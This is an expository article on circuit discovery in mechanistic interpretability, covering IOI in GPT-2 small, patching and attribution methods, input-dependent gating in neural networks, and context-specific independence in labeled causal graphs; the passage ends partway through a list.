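# Input-dependent circuits and context-specific causal structure in neural networks

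## What is a circuit, and why is one reported for a whole task?

A circuit is a part of a neural network that is roughly sufficient to carry out one particular task. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained networks by analyzing their internal computation. Most of this work studies language models, which take in text split into tokens (words and word pieces) and give every possible next token a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Researchers pick a narrow behavior, look for the few parts of the model it depends on, and try to work out what each part does. They usually publish one circuit for the behavior, even though they ran hundreds or thousands of different prompts to find it.

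### The model as a causal graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and copies over a transformed version of the information there. The MLP block works on every position separately. Each component takes the current stream as input and adds its output to the stream. The stream at any depth therefore equals the embedded input plus the sum of all component outputs so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

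Since the stream is a sum, one can treat each component's output as traveling separately to every later component. This gives the computation graph. Its nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the final logits, and its edges are the connections through which one node can affect another. The edges all run forward, so the graph has no loops. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in much of this literature, has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. There are so many because every component connects to all later ones, and because each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. Researchers choose how detailed to make the graph, and can also give every neuron a node, or every head at every token position.

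The graph is also literally a causal model, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) explains. In a structural causal model, some variables take their values from outside, and deterministic functions compute every other variable from its parents. In a transformer, the prompt comes from outside, and the network computes the activations (the numbers each component outputs) from it. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function for one variable with a constant and recomputes the variables that depend on it. This takes a few lines of code in a network, where *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) notes that the small-scale variables can be measured and changed "with perfect precision and accuracy". Researchers who study weather, brains or economies can rarely intervene this way.

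All the low-level causal facts are available, but it is hard to find the few that matter for a given behavior. Geiger and colleagues define Y as a parent of X if there is at least one setting of the other variables at which changing Y changes X. The full graph therefore helps little, because it includes every connection that can matter at some setting, and far fewer of them matter on a given prompt.

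### Indirect object identification

The standard example, used throughout here, is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and generated its prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and things. It measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

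Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups. It finds the names, discards the repeated one, and outputs the other. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the earlier "John" and add a signal to the stream that the name is a repeat. Induction Heads, which use the output of Previous Token Heads, produce the same signal in a different way. At the last word of the prompt, S-Inhibition Heads pass the signal to the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" into the output. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right name less likely, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they keep the model's predictions from being too confident. The researchers found the Backup Name Mover Heads when they disabled all the Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads copied the name instead.

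The 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference with everything outside the circuit switched off. This was a striking result in 2022, and the circuit became a benchmark for automatic methods. Wang and colleagues did not think it was complete. They left the MLP blocks alone, and a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ by as much as 3.09. Later work has also stopped treating the circuit as the final account of the task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) traced IOI one prompt at a time and found circuits that fall into distinct clusters.

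### Choosing the prompts and the replacement values

Wang and colleagues did much of their search by hand. Today's procedure is largely automatic and begins with a dataset of prompts. For each prompt, the researcher writes a counterfactual prompt that is as similar as possible but changes the decisive information. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to". Neither Mary nor John is repeated in this version, and the model assigns the two names about equal probability. Any difference between the two runs is therefore related to which name occurred twice.

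In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual swaps a name for a random one, the resulting circuit is for preferring the right name over a random name, which isn't quite the same as producing the right name.

To test a component or an edge, the researcher ablates it, which means replacing its activation with something uninformative. There are three usual replacements:

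- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset.
- **Mean ablation** uses the average activation over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what they share. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, since an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that some name is repeated.
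- **Resample ablation** uses the value the activation takes on another prompt, often the paired counterfactual. The component then has a value that it really does take on some input. A single replacement is a noisy test, however, and McGrath and colleagues drew on 15 alternative prompts for each one they studied.

Replacing an activation with one from another run is also called activation patching. It is called an interchange intervention when the researcher has a specific hypothesis about what a variable encodes and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

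The kind of ablation affects which circuit is found. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues measured how much circuits differed from the full model, averaged over many circuit sizes, where 0 is a perfect match. One scoring method reached 0.03 when ablating with counterfactual values and 0.29 with means. Part of that gap arises because the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to test circuits.

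### Scoring the edges

The next job is to give every edge a score on every prompt. The direct way is to patch the edge and see how much the output changes:

score(e, x) = L(x | do(e = e′)) − L(x)

Here x is the prompt, e′ is the edge's value on the counterfactual prompt, and L is a loss, such as the negated logit difference. Each edge requires a separate run of the model for each prompt. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, that is over 32 million runs, and GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards.

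Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates all the scores at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

score(u→v, x) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(x)

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and the counterfactual prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the input to v changes. It is like estimating the height of a hill some way off from the slope under your feet. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates tracked the true patching effects only loosely (R² = 0.27). The worst case is flat ground beside a cliff: the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although patching the edge would change the output a great deal.

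Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the slope at several points along the way. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the two prompts in small steps and averages the gradients:

score(u→v, x) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1, …, m

where z and z′ are the embedded prompts. Five steps were enough in practice. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small the scores correlated above 0.8 with those from real patching. On IOI, though, circuits built from either gradient method leveled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from real patching quickly passed 80%. Mueller and colleagues later ranked one version of EAP-IG best on average across their benchmark. Exact patching did not always come first there, which makes sense: it too scores edges one at a time, and the effect of removing many edges together need not be the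 sum of the separate effects.

### From scores to a circuit

The researcher now has a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each edge. The usual procedure is to average each column, rank the edges by the absolute value of their average, and add edges from the top until the circuit performs well enough. Ranking by absolute value also keeps edges that work against the right answer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give 80% or more of the model's behavior on held-out prompts as the usual target. For example, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, averaged component scores over 500 prompt pairs, searched for the circuit size that reached 85%, and repeated the process with five random samples of the data. For the final test on IOI, Mueller and colleagues hold back prompts whose names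 and objects appear nowhere in the public training and test data.

The main alternative to such a table is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts with the complete graph and works backward from the output. At each node, it patches the incoming edges one at a time and measures how far the model's output distribution moves from the original, averaged over the prompts. If patching an edge increases this shift by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently and runs the next test on the thinned graph. Each test therefore reflects the edges already removed, unlike the separate scores in a table. However, ACDC needs a great many model runs, and its result depends somewhat on the order of the tests. On the task of completing "The war lasted from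 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

### Measuring and comparing circuits

To say how good a circuit is, most recent papers report its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is the performance measure, here the logit difference averaged over the test prompts. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 2.8 for the circuit and 0 for the empty circuit, faithfulness is 0.8.

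Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit that keeps the Name Mover Heads but leaves out the Negative Name Mover Heads lacks the parts that pull the right answer down. Its output can therefore favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model's does, which gives a faithfulness above 1. A circuit made up mostly of the negative heads could do worse than no circuit at all, which gives a value below 0. A score above 1 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit is an especially good explanation. And because m is an average, a faithfulness of 0.8 may mean that the circuit recovers four fifths of the behavior on every prompt, or all of it on most prompts and none on the rest.

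Researchers commonly compare two circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges found in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 score 50/150, or about 0.33. Node similarity, calculated the same way, tends to be higher. Hanna and colleagues found node similarities of at least 0.25 between circuits for quite unrelated tasks, where the edge similarities were often between 0.05 and 0.15. They also warn against reading too much into middling values. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node similarity of 0.58, yet the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

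### Why only one circuit comes out

Researchers have decent reasons to pool prompts. Scores for a single prompt are noisy, and Barez and colleagues say that what they call task-level circuit discovery aggregates across prompts to reduce that noise. Researchers also want to draw conclusions about the IOI task rather than about one sentence on Mary and John.

But pooling prompts assumes that the model processes them all in the same way. Rai and colleagues point out that the usual workflow has no step for checking this and cannot return more than one circuit if the assumption is false. The same is true of ACDC, which averages over prompts in every pruning decision. The assumption was also built into the format of the community competition based on the MIB benchmark, described by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. For each model and task, a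 team could submit one set of edge scores or one circuit at each of nine sizes, but not a circuit that depends on the prompt. One of the most successful entries discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) find a circuit for each prompt instead of averaging, but they still define a single circuit for the task, made up of the components that appear in at least a set share of the prompts' circuits.

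These steps are sound if the model computes the answer by the same mechanism on every prompt, with only noise differing between prompts. If the model has two mechanisms for finding the indirect object and uses each on half of the prompts, the steps still return one list of edges with one faithfulness score.

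## How can a network with fixed weights use different parts on different inputs?

A network's weights and computation graph stay the same once training ends. But the graph shows only where influence is possible, and an edge between two variables belongs in it even if one affects the other at just one setting of the remaining variables.

Part of each connection in a transformer is constant. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this part in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They multiply the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one and call the product "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one adds to the residual stream. If the whole network were linear, changing a value by one unit would change the output by the same amount on every prompt. Any difference in this effect between prompts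 must therefore come from the nonlinear parts, chiefly the activation functions in the MLP blocks and the attention weights. Some models also have a router that picks which blocks to run.

### Units that switch off

The simplest nonlinear unit, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). The unit passes on any change in its inputs while z is positive, but when z is negative, its output stays zero unless a change pushes z above zero.

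*What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) writes this switching into the formula for the network. With three layers it becomes

f(x) = W₃ S₂(x) (W₂ S₁(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The weights W and biases b are fixed. S₁(x) and S₂(x) are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For any on/off pattern, the network computes one linear map plus a constant. It divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides and applies a different linear map in each. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) works through a small network with three such regions for a version of the XOR problem (determining whether exactly one of two inputs is on).

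Two on/off patterns can also give the same linear map. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) gives the example of a layer whose units are all off. Nothing before that layer can then affect the output, so it doesn't matter which earlier units are on. The paper also shows that such cases are uncommon, and that most patterns have their own linear map.

In language models with ReLU-type units, most units are off at any moment. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BitSparse* that 92.7% of the activations inside the MLP blocks of Nemotron-H-8B, which uses a squared ReLU, were exactly zero. This share varied little across 256 batches of text, with a minimum of 91.8%. However, different tokens switch on different units. In a smaller model, the share of zeros rose during training from about 50% to 82%.

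Most current models don't have such a clean switch. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used design is SwiGLU, found in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models:

MLP(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z) is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. Each unit computes two sums and multiplies one by the SiLU of the other, the gating sum. When the gating sum is strongly negative, the product is usually close to zero but rarely exactly zero, so units are off to varying degrees.

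Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many of these small values a model can do without. For each input, they kept the largest activations and set the rest to zero, then found the highest share of zeros at which the model kept 99% of its original accuracy. For the activations just before W_down, that share was 50% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, 74% in the 27-billion-parameter one, and 52% in Llama 3.1 8B. The share also varied considerably between tasks. So these models can do without at least half of these units on a typical input, but which units count as "in use" depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

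### Attention and routing

An attention head has fixed weights too, but the input determines where it gets its information. At position t its output is

h(x)ₜ = Σₛ Aₜₛ(x) · W_OV xₛ, where Aₜ(x) = softmaxₛ(xₜᵀ W_QK xₛ)

The matrix W_OV determines what the head copies from a position and in what form. W_QK compares the stream at position t with the stream at each earlier position s, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Elhage and colleagues point out that where the head copies from is determined separately from what it copies.

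In the IOI circuit, for example, the Name Mover Heads attend mostly to "Mary" when the sentence repeats "John", and to "John" when it repeats "Mary". This appears as a change of edges in a graph with a node for each head at each position. A graph with one node per head may not show the change, because the same edges can serve both prompts. Attention weights also sum to 1, so raising the score of one name lowers the weight on the other, even when nothing about the other name has changed.

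One can separate the two jobs by running the model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and holding them at those values in the second. In the simplified models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which have no MLP blocks or normalization, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did the same for complete models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, by also holding the gates and the normalization factors fixed. The resulting linear map reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. Every input sequence needs its own map, and unlike the map of a ReLU region, it is accurate only at that exact input. It shows almost exactly how the parts of one output add up, but it cannot predict the effect of an intervention that changes the gates or the attention.

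The switch is easiest to see in mixture-of-experts layers, which many of the largest language models now use. Each layer replaces the single MLP block with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them and runs only the highest-scoring few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations in a single layer. An expert that doesn't run has exactly zero effect on that token, so no cutoff is needed to decide whether it was active. Szatkowski and colleagues found that many activations inside each expert are also dispensable, so a list of the experts that ran is still not a circuit. Changing something earlier in the network can also make the router pick an expert that was idle before.

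### Separating the fixed part from the changing part

Ideally, a researcher could look at an edge and tell what the weights and the prompt each contribute to it. This is hard with ordinary MLP blocks, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things and a single concept is spread over many neurons.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a stand-in. A transcoder is a much wider ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to produce the same output as an MLP block from the same input, with a penalty that keeps most of its units off. Its units, called features, are often easier to interpret. Each has an encoder vector e, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the stream when active. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

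contribution(i→j, x) = zᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ(x) depends on the prompt, while the product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the weights. If the product is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 8, the feature contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4. On a prompt where feature i is off, it contributes nothing, even though the product is still 0.5.

Dunefsky and colleagues explain with an example why both factors are useful. Suppose that patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. You can't tell from that prompt alone whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether the later feature is sometimes off when the Polish one is on. Averaging over many prompts hides how important the connection was on any one of them.

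The fixed factor can be informative without any prompt. For GPT-2 small's task of completing a year with a later one, the researchers ranked the fixed connections that lead from the first MLP block, through one attention head, to the important features in a late MLP block. Some of the strongest connections came from features for two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

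The formula leaves out several things, however. What it gives is a contribution to the sum inside feature j's ReLU. If that sum remains negative, feature j stays off and the contribution has no further effect. The formula also covers only the direct path. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a corrected version from earlier work that puts a matrix J(x) between the two vectors:

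contribution(i→j, x) = zᵢ(x) · (dᵢᵀ J(x) eⱼ)

J(x) describes how the layers in between carry a change forward, with attention, normalization and activation functions held at their values for that prompt. The second factor therefore depends on the input. The researchers found that many strong weight-based connections matched those in graphs traced on relevant prompts, but others did not hold across contexts. They therefore kept only connections much stronger than the rest, then ran the tokens these pointed to through the model to see whether the feature activated.

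Both versions also take the attention weights as given, which can leave out the main step. *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which show such contributions for one prompt in a copy of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the graph for a multiple-choice question on the year World War II ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers with "B". The graph has a strong edge from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that option rather than "A" or "C". The researchers therefore broke the attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. They found that the heads attend more to positions with a "correct answer" feature, and they could change the model's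 answer by weakening this feature on option B and adding it to another option.

### A small switch worked through

All of these cases have one value that controls whether another gets through. Two ReLU units are enough to reproduce this. Let a and b be any numbers between 0 and 10, let c be either 0 or 1, and define

h1 = ReLU(a − 10c)
h2 = ReLU(b − 10(1 − c))
y = h1 + h2

When c = 0, h1 equals a. The sum inside h2 is b − 10, which is never positive, so h2 is 0 and y = a. When c = 1, h1 is 0 and h2 equals b, so y = b. The weights are the same in both cases, and c determines which input reaches the output.

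Take a = 3 and b = 7. When c = 0, y is 3. Changing a changes y, but changing b within its range does not. Setting h1 to some value v makes y equal to v, and setting h2 to v makes y equal to 3 + v, so y responds to h2 even though h2 was contributing nothing. Changing c to 1 makes y equal to 7, and y then depends on b but not on a. Setting h1 to v now makes y equal to 7 + v, and setting h2 to v makes y equal to v.

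Circuit searches usually replace the value on one edge at a time with that edge's value from another prompt. The table shows y after each replacement, using a comparison prompt with a = 5, b = 2, and either the same c as the original prompt or the other value of c.

| Edge replaced | Original c = 0, comparison c = 0 | Original c = 0, comparison c = 1 | Original c = 1, comparison c = 1 | Original c = 1, comparison c = 0 |
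|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| a → h1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| b → h2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| c → h1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| c → h2 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| h1 → y | 5 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| h2 → y | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The network never produces the value 12 by itself. Replacing a single edge resulted in both units being on at once, which cannot happen on any allowed input.

### Ineffective edges and idle edges

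When c = 0, the edges b → h2 and h2 → y both seem to do nothing, but for different reasons.

The edge b → h2 is ineffective when c = 0, because h2 is then 0 for every value b can take, from 0 to 10. Replacing b with its value from any other allowed prompt therefore leaves h2 unchanged. This depends on the range of b, since h2 would be 2 if b could reach 12. The labeled causal graphs in the next section record a condition such as c = 0 as a label on the edge.

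The edge h2 → y is only idle when c = 0, because h2 is then always 0. The function that computes y adds h2 at full strength, whatever c is. Replacing h2 with its value from another prompt with c = 0 leaves y at 3, because that value is also 0. Replacing it with its value from the prompt with c = 1, which is 2, raises y to 5.

Other kinds of ablation disagree about the idle edge in the same way. Zero ablation replaces 0 with 0, so it has no effect. The result of mean ablation depends on the reference prompts. If half of them have c = 1 and b averages 5, the mean of h2 is 2.5 and y becomes 5.5; if they all have c = 0, nothing changes. The transcoder formula separates the two edges. Perhaps surprisingly, with b as the source, it gives the ineffective edge b → h2 a contribution of 7, because b is 7 and the weight is 1, and gives the idle edge 0.

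Gradients have a different problem. Suppose that the comparison prompt differs only in c, with a and b still 3 and 7. At c = 0 the unit h2 is off and its gradient is zero, so edge attribution patching gives both c → h2 and b → h2 a score of 0. That is correct for b → h2, but patching c → h2 actually raises y by 7. For c → h1 the estimate is −10 and the true effect is −3. Averaging the gradient over many small steps from c = 0 to c = 1, as EAP-IG does, gives the correct effects here, 7 for c → h2 and −3 for c → h1, because h1 is on for the first 30% of the way and h2 is on for the rest.

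The choice of comparison prompts can greatly change the circuit. If every comparison prompt has the same c as the original, the circuit is a → h1 → y for c = 0 and b → h2 → y for c = 1. These circuits share no edges, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. If the comparison prompts have the other value of c, each circuit contains five of the six edges and they share four, for a similarity of 0.67. Both results are correct. Comparisons with the same c show how the network computes y with the switch in a given position, while comparisons with the other c also include the edges that set the switch.

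Real tasks involve the same choice, usually without a known c. The usual IOI counterfactual repeats neither candidate's name, so edges that carry information about the repetition lose it when patched. If the counterfactual instead used two new names but repeated the one in the same position, much of that information would be the same in both prompts, and the edges carrying it could look unimportant even though the model relies on them.

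### Components, edges and signals

"The circuit changed" can mean that different components matter, as when c selects h1 or h2, or when a router runs different experts. It can also mean that the components stay the same but the edges between them change. For example, a head might get the decisive information from one earlier head on some prompts and from another on others, while a list of important heads would be the same for both sets of prompts.

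The same edges can carry different signals on different inputs. An edge in the small example carries one number, but an edge into a head in GPT-2 small carries a vector of 768 numbers, and the head's attention may depend on only a few directions in that vector. An earlier component can write along different directions on different prompts. Franco and colleagues trace circuits at the level of these directions and find, for example, that one Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small receives very different signals depending on the order of the names. A list of edges doesn't include these differences, so two circuits can have a Jaccard similarity of 1 and still pass on different information.

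The active parts can differ from prompt to prompt even when the computation they carry out is the same. For example, two experts may have learned nearly the same function, or two ReLU patterns may give the same linear map.

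## What do context-specific independence and labeled causal graphs add?

The theory of context-specific independence came from work on Bayesian networks in the 1990s, not from work on neural networks. But it deals with the same situation as the small switch above, where one variable determines whether another has any effect.

### Independence in some contexts but not others

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without loops whose nodes are random variables. Each node comes with a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Missing edges stand for independences. X is conditionally independent of Y given Z if learning Y tells you nothing more about X once you know Z:

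P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) for all x, y and z with P(y, z) > 0

Conditional independence given Z has to hold at every value of Z. An edge therefore stays in the causal graph, as it does in the computation graph, even if it matters at only one setting of the other parents.

Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, defined a weaker condition. It only has to hold in a context, which is a particular assignment c of values to some variables C:

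P(x | y, z, c) = P(x | z, c) for all x, y and z with P(y, z, c) > 0

In their example, X has three true-or-false parents, U, V and W, so its full probability table has eight rows. When U is true, X has the same probability whatever V and W are, so the table needs only five different entries, one for when U is true and four for when it is false. The graph does not show this regularity, because V and W still affect X when U is false and so remain its parents.

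*Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) uses an older example about a guard who watches people approach a building. Each person is a worker, a visitor or a spy, and the guard can see the person's gender and whether they wear a badge. Spies always wear a badge, visitors never do, and female workers wear one more often than male workers. Gender therefore helps predict whether someone wears a badge only among workers. An ordinary graph needs an edge from gender to badge and 11 free probabilities: 2 for the type of person, 3 for gender and 6 for badges. Since gender doesn't change the badge probability for spies or for visitors, 4 badge probabilities are enough, which brings the total to 9.

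Pensar and colleagues keep a single graph and write {spy, visitor} on the edge from gender to badge, instead of drawing one graph for workers and another for everybody else.

### How the labels work

A labeled directed acyclic graph (LDAG) is a directed acyclic graph whose edges can have labels. The label on an edge from X to Y lists the combinations of values of Y's other parents at which Y is independent of X. An edge can therefore have a label only if its target has at least two parents.

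Boutilier and colleagues stored the same kind of information in a decision tree for each node. A tree splits on the parents in some order, which can hide part of the structure. Suppose U = 0 makes V irrelevant and V = 0 makes U irrelevant. A tree that splits on U first shows that V is irrelevant when U = 0, but it spreads the other fact over two branches. In an LDAG, each fact is a label on its own edge.

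To get the context-specific graph, you fix some variables to set the context, then remove every edge whose label that context satisfies. A context satisfies a label if the label contains the resulting combination of parent values, whatever values the unfixed parents take.

You can then read independences from this graph with d-separation, the usual test for Bayesian networks. The test checks every path between two variables, regardless of arrow direction. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path closes the path, unless two arrows on the path meet at that variable, as in X → Z ← Y. Such a path is closed at Z unless you condition on Z or something downstream of it. If all paths are closed, the two variables are independent given the conditions. The test is called CSI-separation when you apply it to a context-specific graph and include the context among the conditions.

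Every independence that CSI-separation finds is real, but it misses some. Boutilier and colleagues had a theorem that the test finds every independence the structure implies, which turned out to be too strong. In the chain p → q → r, for example, p might affect q only when c = 0, and q might affect r only when c = 1. Then p never affects r, but both edges belong in the graph, and the path looks open unless you check each value of c separately. Pensar and colleagues give examples of this kind, and credit Koller and Friedman with noticing that one may have to reason by cases. There is no quick general method for this. In *Decomposable Context-Specific Models*, Alexandr, Duarte and Vill (2022) completely describe the context-specific independences of one well-behaved class of models, but note that doing so for an LDAG is coNP-hard in general.

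Pensar and colleagues also require LDAGs to be maximal and regular. In a maximal LDAG, the labels include every condition that follows from the other labels. Suppose that X has parents U, V and W, and write f(u, v) for the probabilities of X when W = 1. If V makes no difference at either value of U, and U makes no difference when V = 0, then

f(0, 1) = f(0, 0) = f(1, 0) = f(1, 1)

so U makes no difference when V = 1 either, and its label must include that case. Without this rule, two graphs could have different labels and mean the same thing. Regularity means that no label covers every combination of the other parents' values. An edge with such a label would never have an effect, so it should not be in the graph at all.

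### The labels of the ReLU switch

The switch had h1 = ReLU(a − 10c), h2 = ReLU(b − 10(1 − c)) and y = h1 + h2, with a and b between 0 and 10 and c equal to 0 or 1. LDAGs are for discrete variables, so we take a and b to be whole numbers. The network is deterministic, so "independent" here means that a node's value stays the same when one parent changes and the others stay fixed.

| Edge | Other parent of the target | Label | Reason |
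|---|---|---|---|
| a → h1 | c | c = 1 | a − 10 is never positive, so h1 is 0 for every a |
| c → h1 | a | a = 0 | h1 is 0 for both values of c |
| b → h2 | c | c = 0 | b − 10 is never positive, so h2 is 0 for every b |
| c → h2 | b | b = 0 | h2 is 0 for both values of c |
| h1 → y | h2 | none | y changes with h1 at every value of h2 |
| h2 → y | h1 | none | y changes with h2 at every value of h1 |

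The labels a = 0 and b = 0 are easy to miss. They are there because when an input is 0, letting it through or blocking it gives the same result. If a and b are both 0, both edges from c drop out, and y is 0 whatever c is. The labels are maximal and regular.

When c = 0, b is disconnected from y, and when c = 1, a is disconnected from y. The unlabeled graph has paths to y from both a and b, so it doesn't show that only one of them can affect y at a time.

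The edge h2 → y has no label, although it is idle whenever c = 0. A label can mention only the target's other parents. The only other parent of y is h1, and no value of h1 stops h2 from changing y. The label can't mention c because c is not a parent of y. The context-specific graph for c = 0 therefore keeps h2 → y, which is correct because patching h2 would change y.

### Causal effects that can be found only with CSI

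Researchers who cannot intervene must infer causal effects from observations. The standard rules for this, known as do-calculus, use only the unlabeled graph. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2020) shows that labels can make it possible to calculate an effect that cannot be calculated using the unlabeled graph alone.

In their first example, X may affect Y, an unobserved variable L may affect both, and an observed variable A may affect both too. The trouble is L, since X and Y could be correlated just because L influences both. Now add two labels. L has no effect on X when A = 0, and X has no effect on Y when A = 1. In the case A = 0, nothing hidden distorts the relation between X and Y, so the observed relation is the causal one. In the case A = 1, setting X does nothing to Y, so Y keeps its usual distribution. Together,

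P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | A = 0, X) P(A = 0) + P(Y | A = 1) P(A = 1)

Suppose A and L are fair coins. When A = 0, X is another fair coin and Y copies X. When A = 1, both X and Y copy L. Y always equals X in the data, so X appears to fully determine Y, even if we use the usual method of comparing cases with the same A. By the formula, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if we set X to 1 and 0.25 if we set X to 0, so the true effect is 0.5, half the apparent effect of 1.

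Tikka and colleagues also treat interventions as contexts. They give X an extra parent that is normally off. When this parent is on, it alone sets X, and labels make every other edge into X ineffective. Their calculus of eight rules then includes do-calculus as a special case.

Without CSI, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an effect can be calculated from the data, but with the labels of an LDAG, deciding that it cannot is NP-hard. Tikka and colleagues prove this by encoding a standard hard logic problem in the tables. Solving each context separately and combining the answers doesn't avoid this difficulty, because an effect may be calculable in every context-specific graph and still not be calculable overall. They therefore wrote a search program, which they tested on random graphs of seven to nine variables with a limit of 30 minutes. Any formula the program finds is correct,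 but a formula may exist even when the program finds none.

### A changed mechanism or too little variation

So far, the labels of the switch have described what would happen under an intervention. Labels based only on observing the network would be different. The unit h1 is positive only when c = 0, and h2 is then always 0. Among all runs with h1 = 3, h2 never varies, so y is trivially independent of it. Under the definition, h2 → y would then get a label for every positive value of h1. Tikka and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that every combination of values has nonzero probability, but a deterministic network violates that assumption.

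Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, study this problem with data from the outside world in mind. Suppose that some quantity Y depends on temperature, but only above freezing, and that it never gets above freezing in winter. Temperature and Y are independent in the winter data. Nothing about the way temperature affects Y has changed, though; winter just never reaches the range where it matters. They distinguish three graphs:

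- The **union graph** has an edge wherever one variable affects another somewhere in the combined data.
- The **physical graph** for a context fixes the context variable and asks which edges have an effect over the range of values seen in *all* contexts. In winter it still has the edge from temperature to Y.
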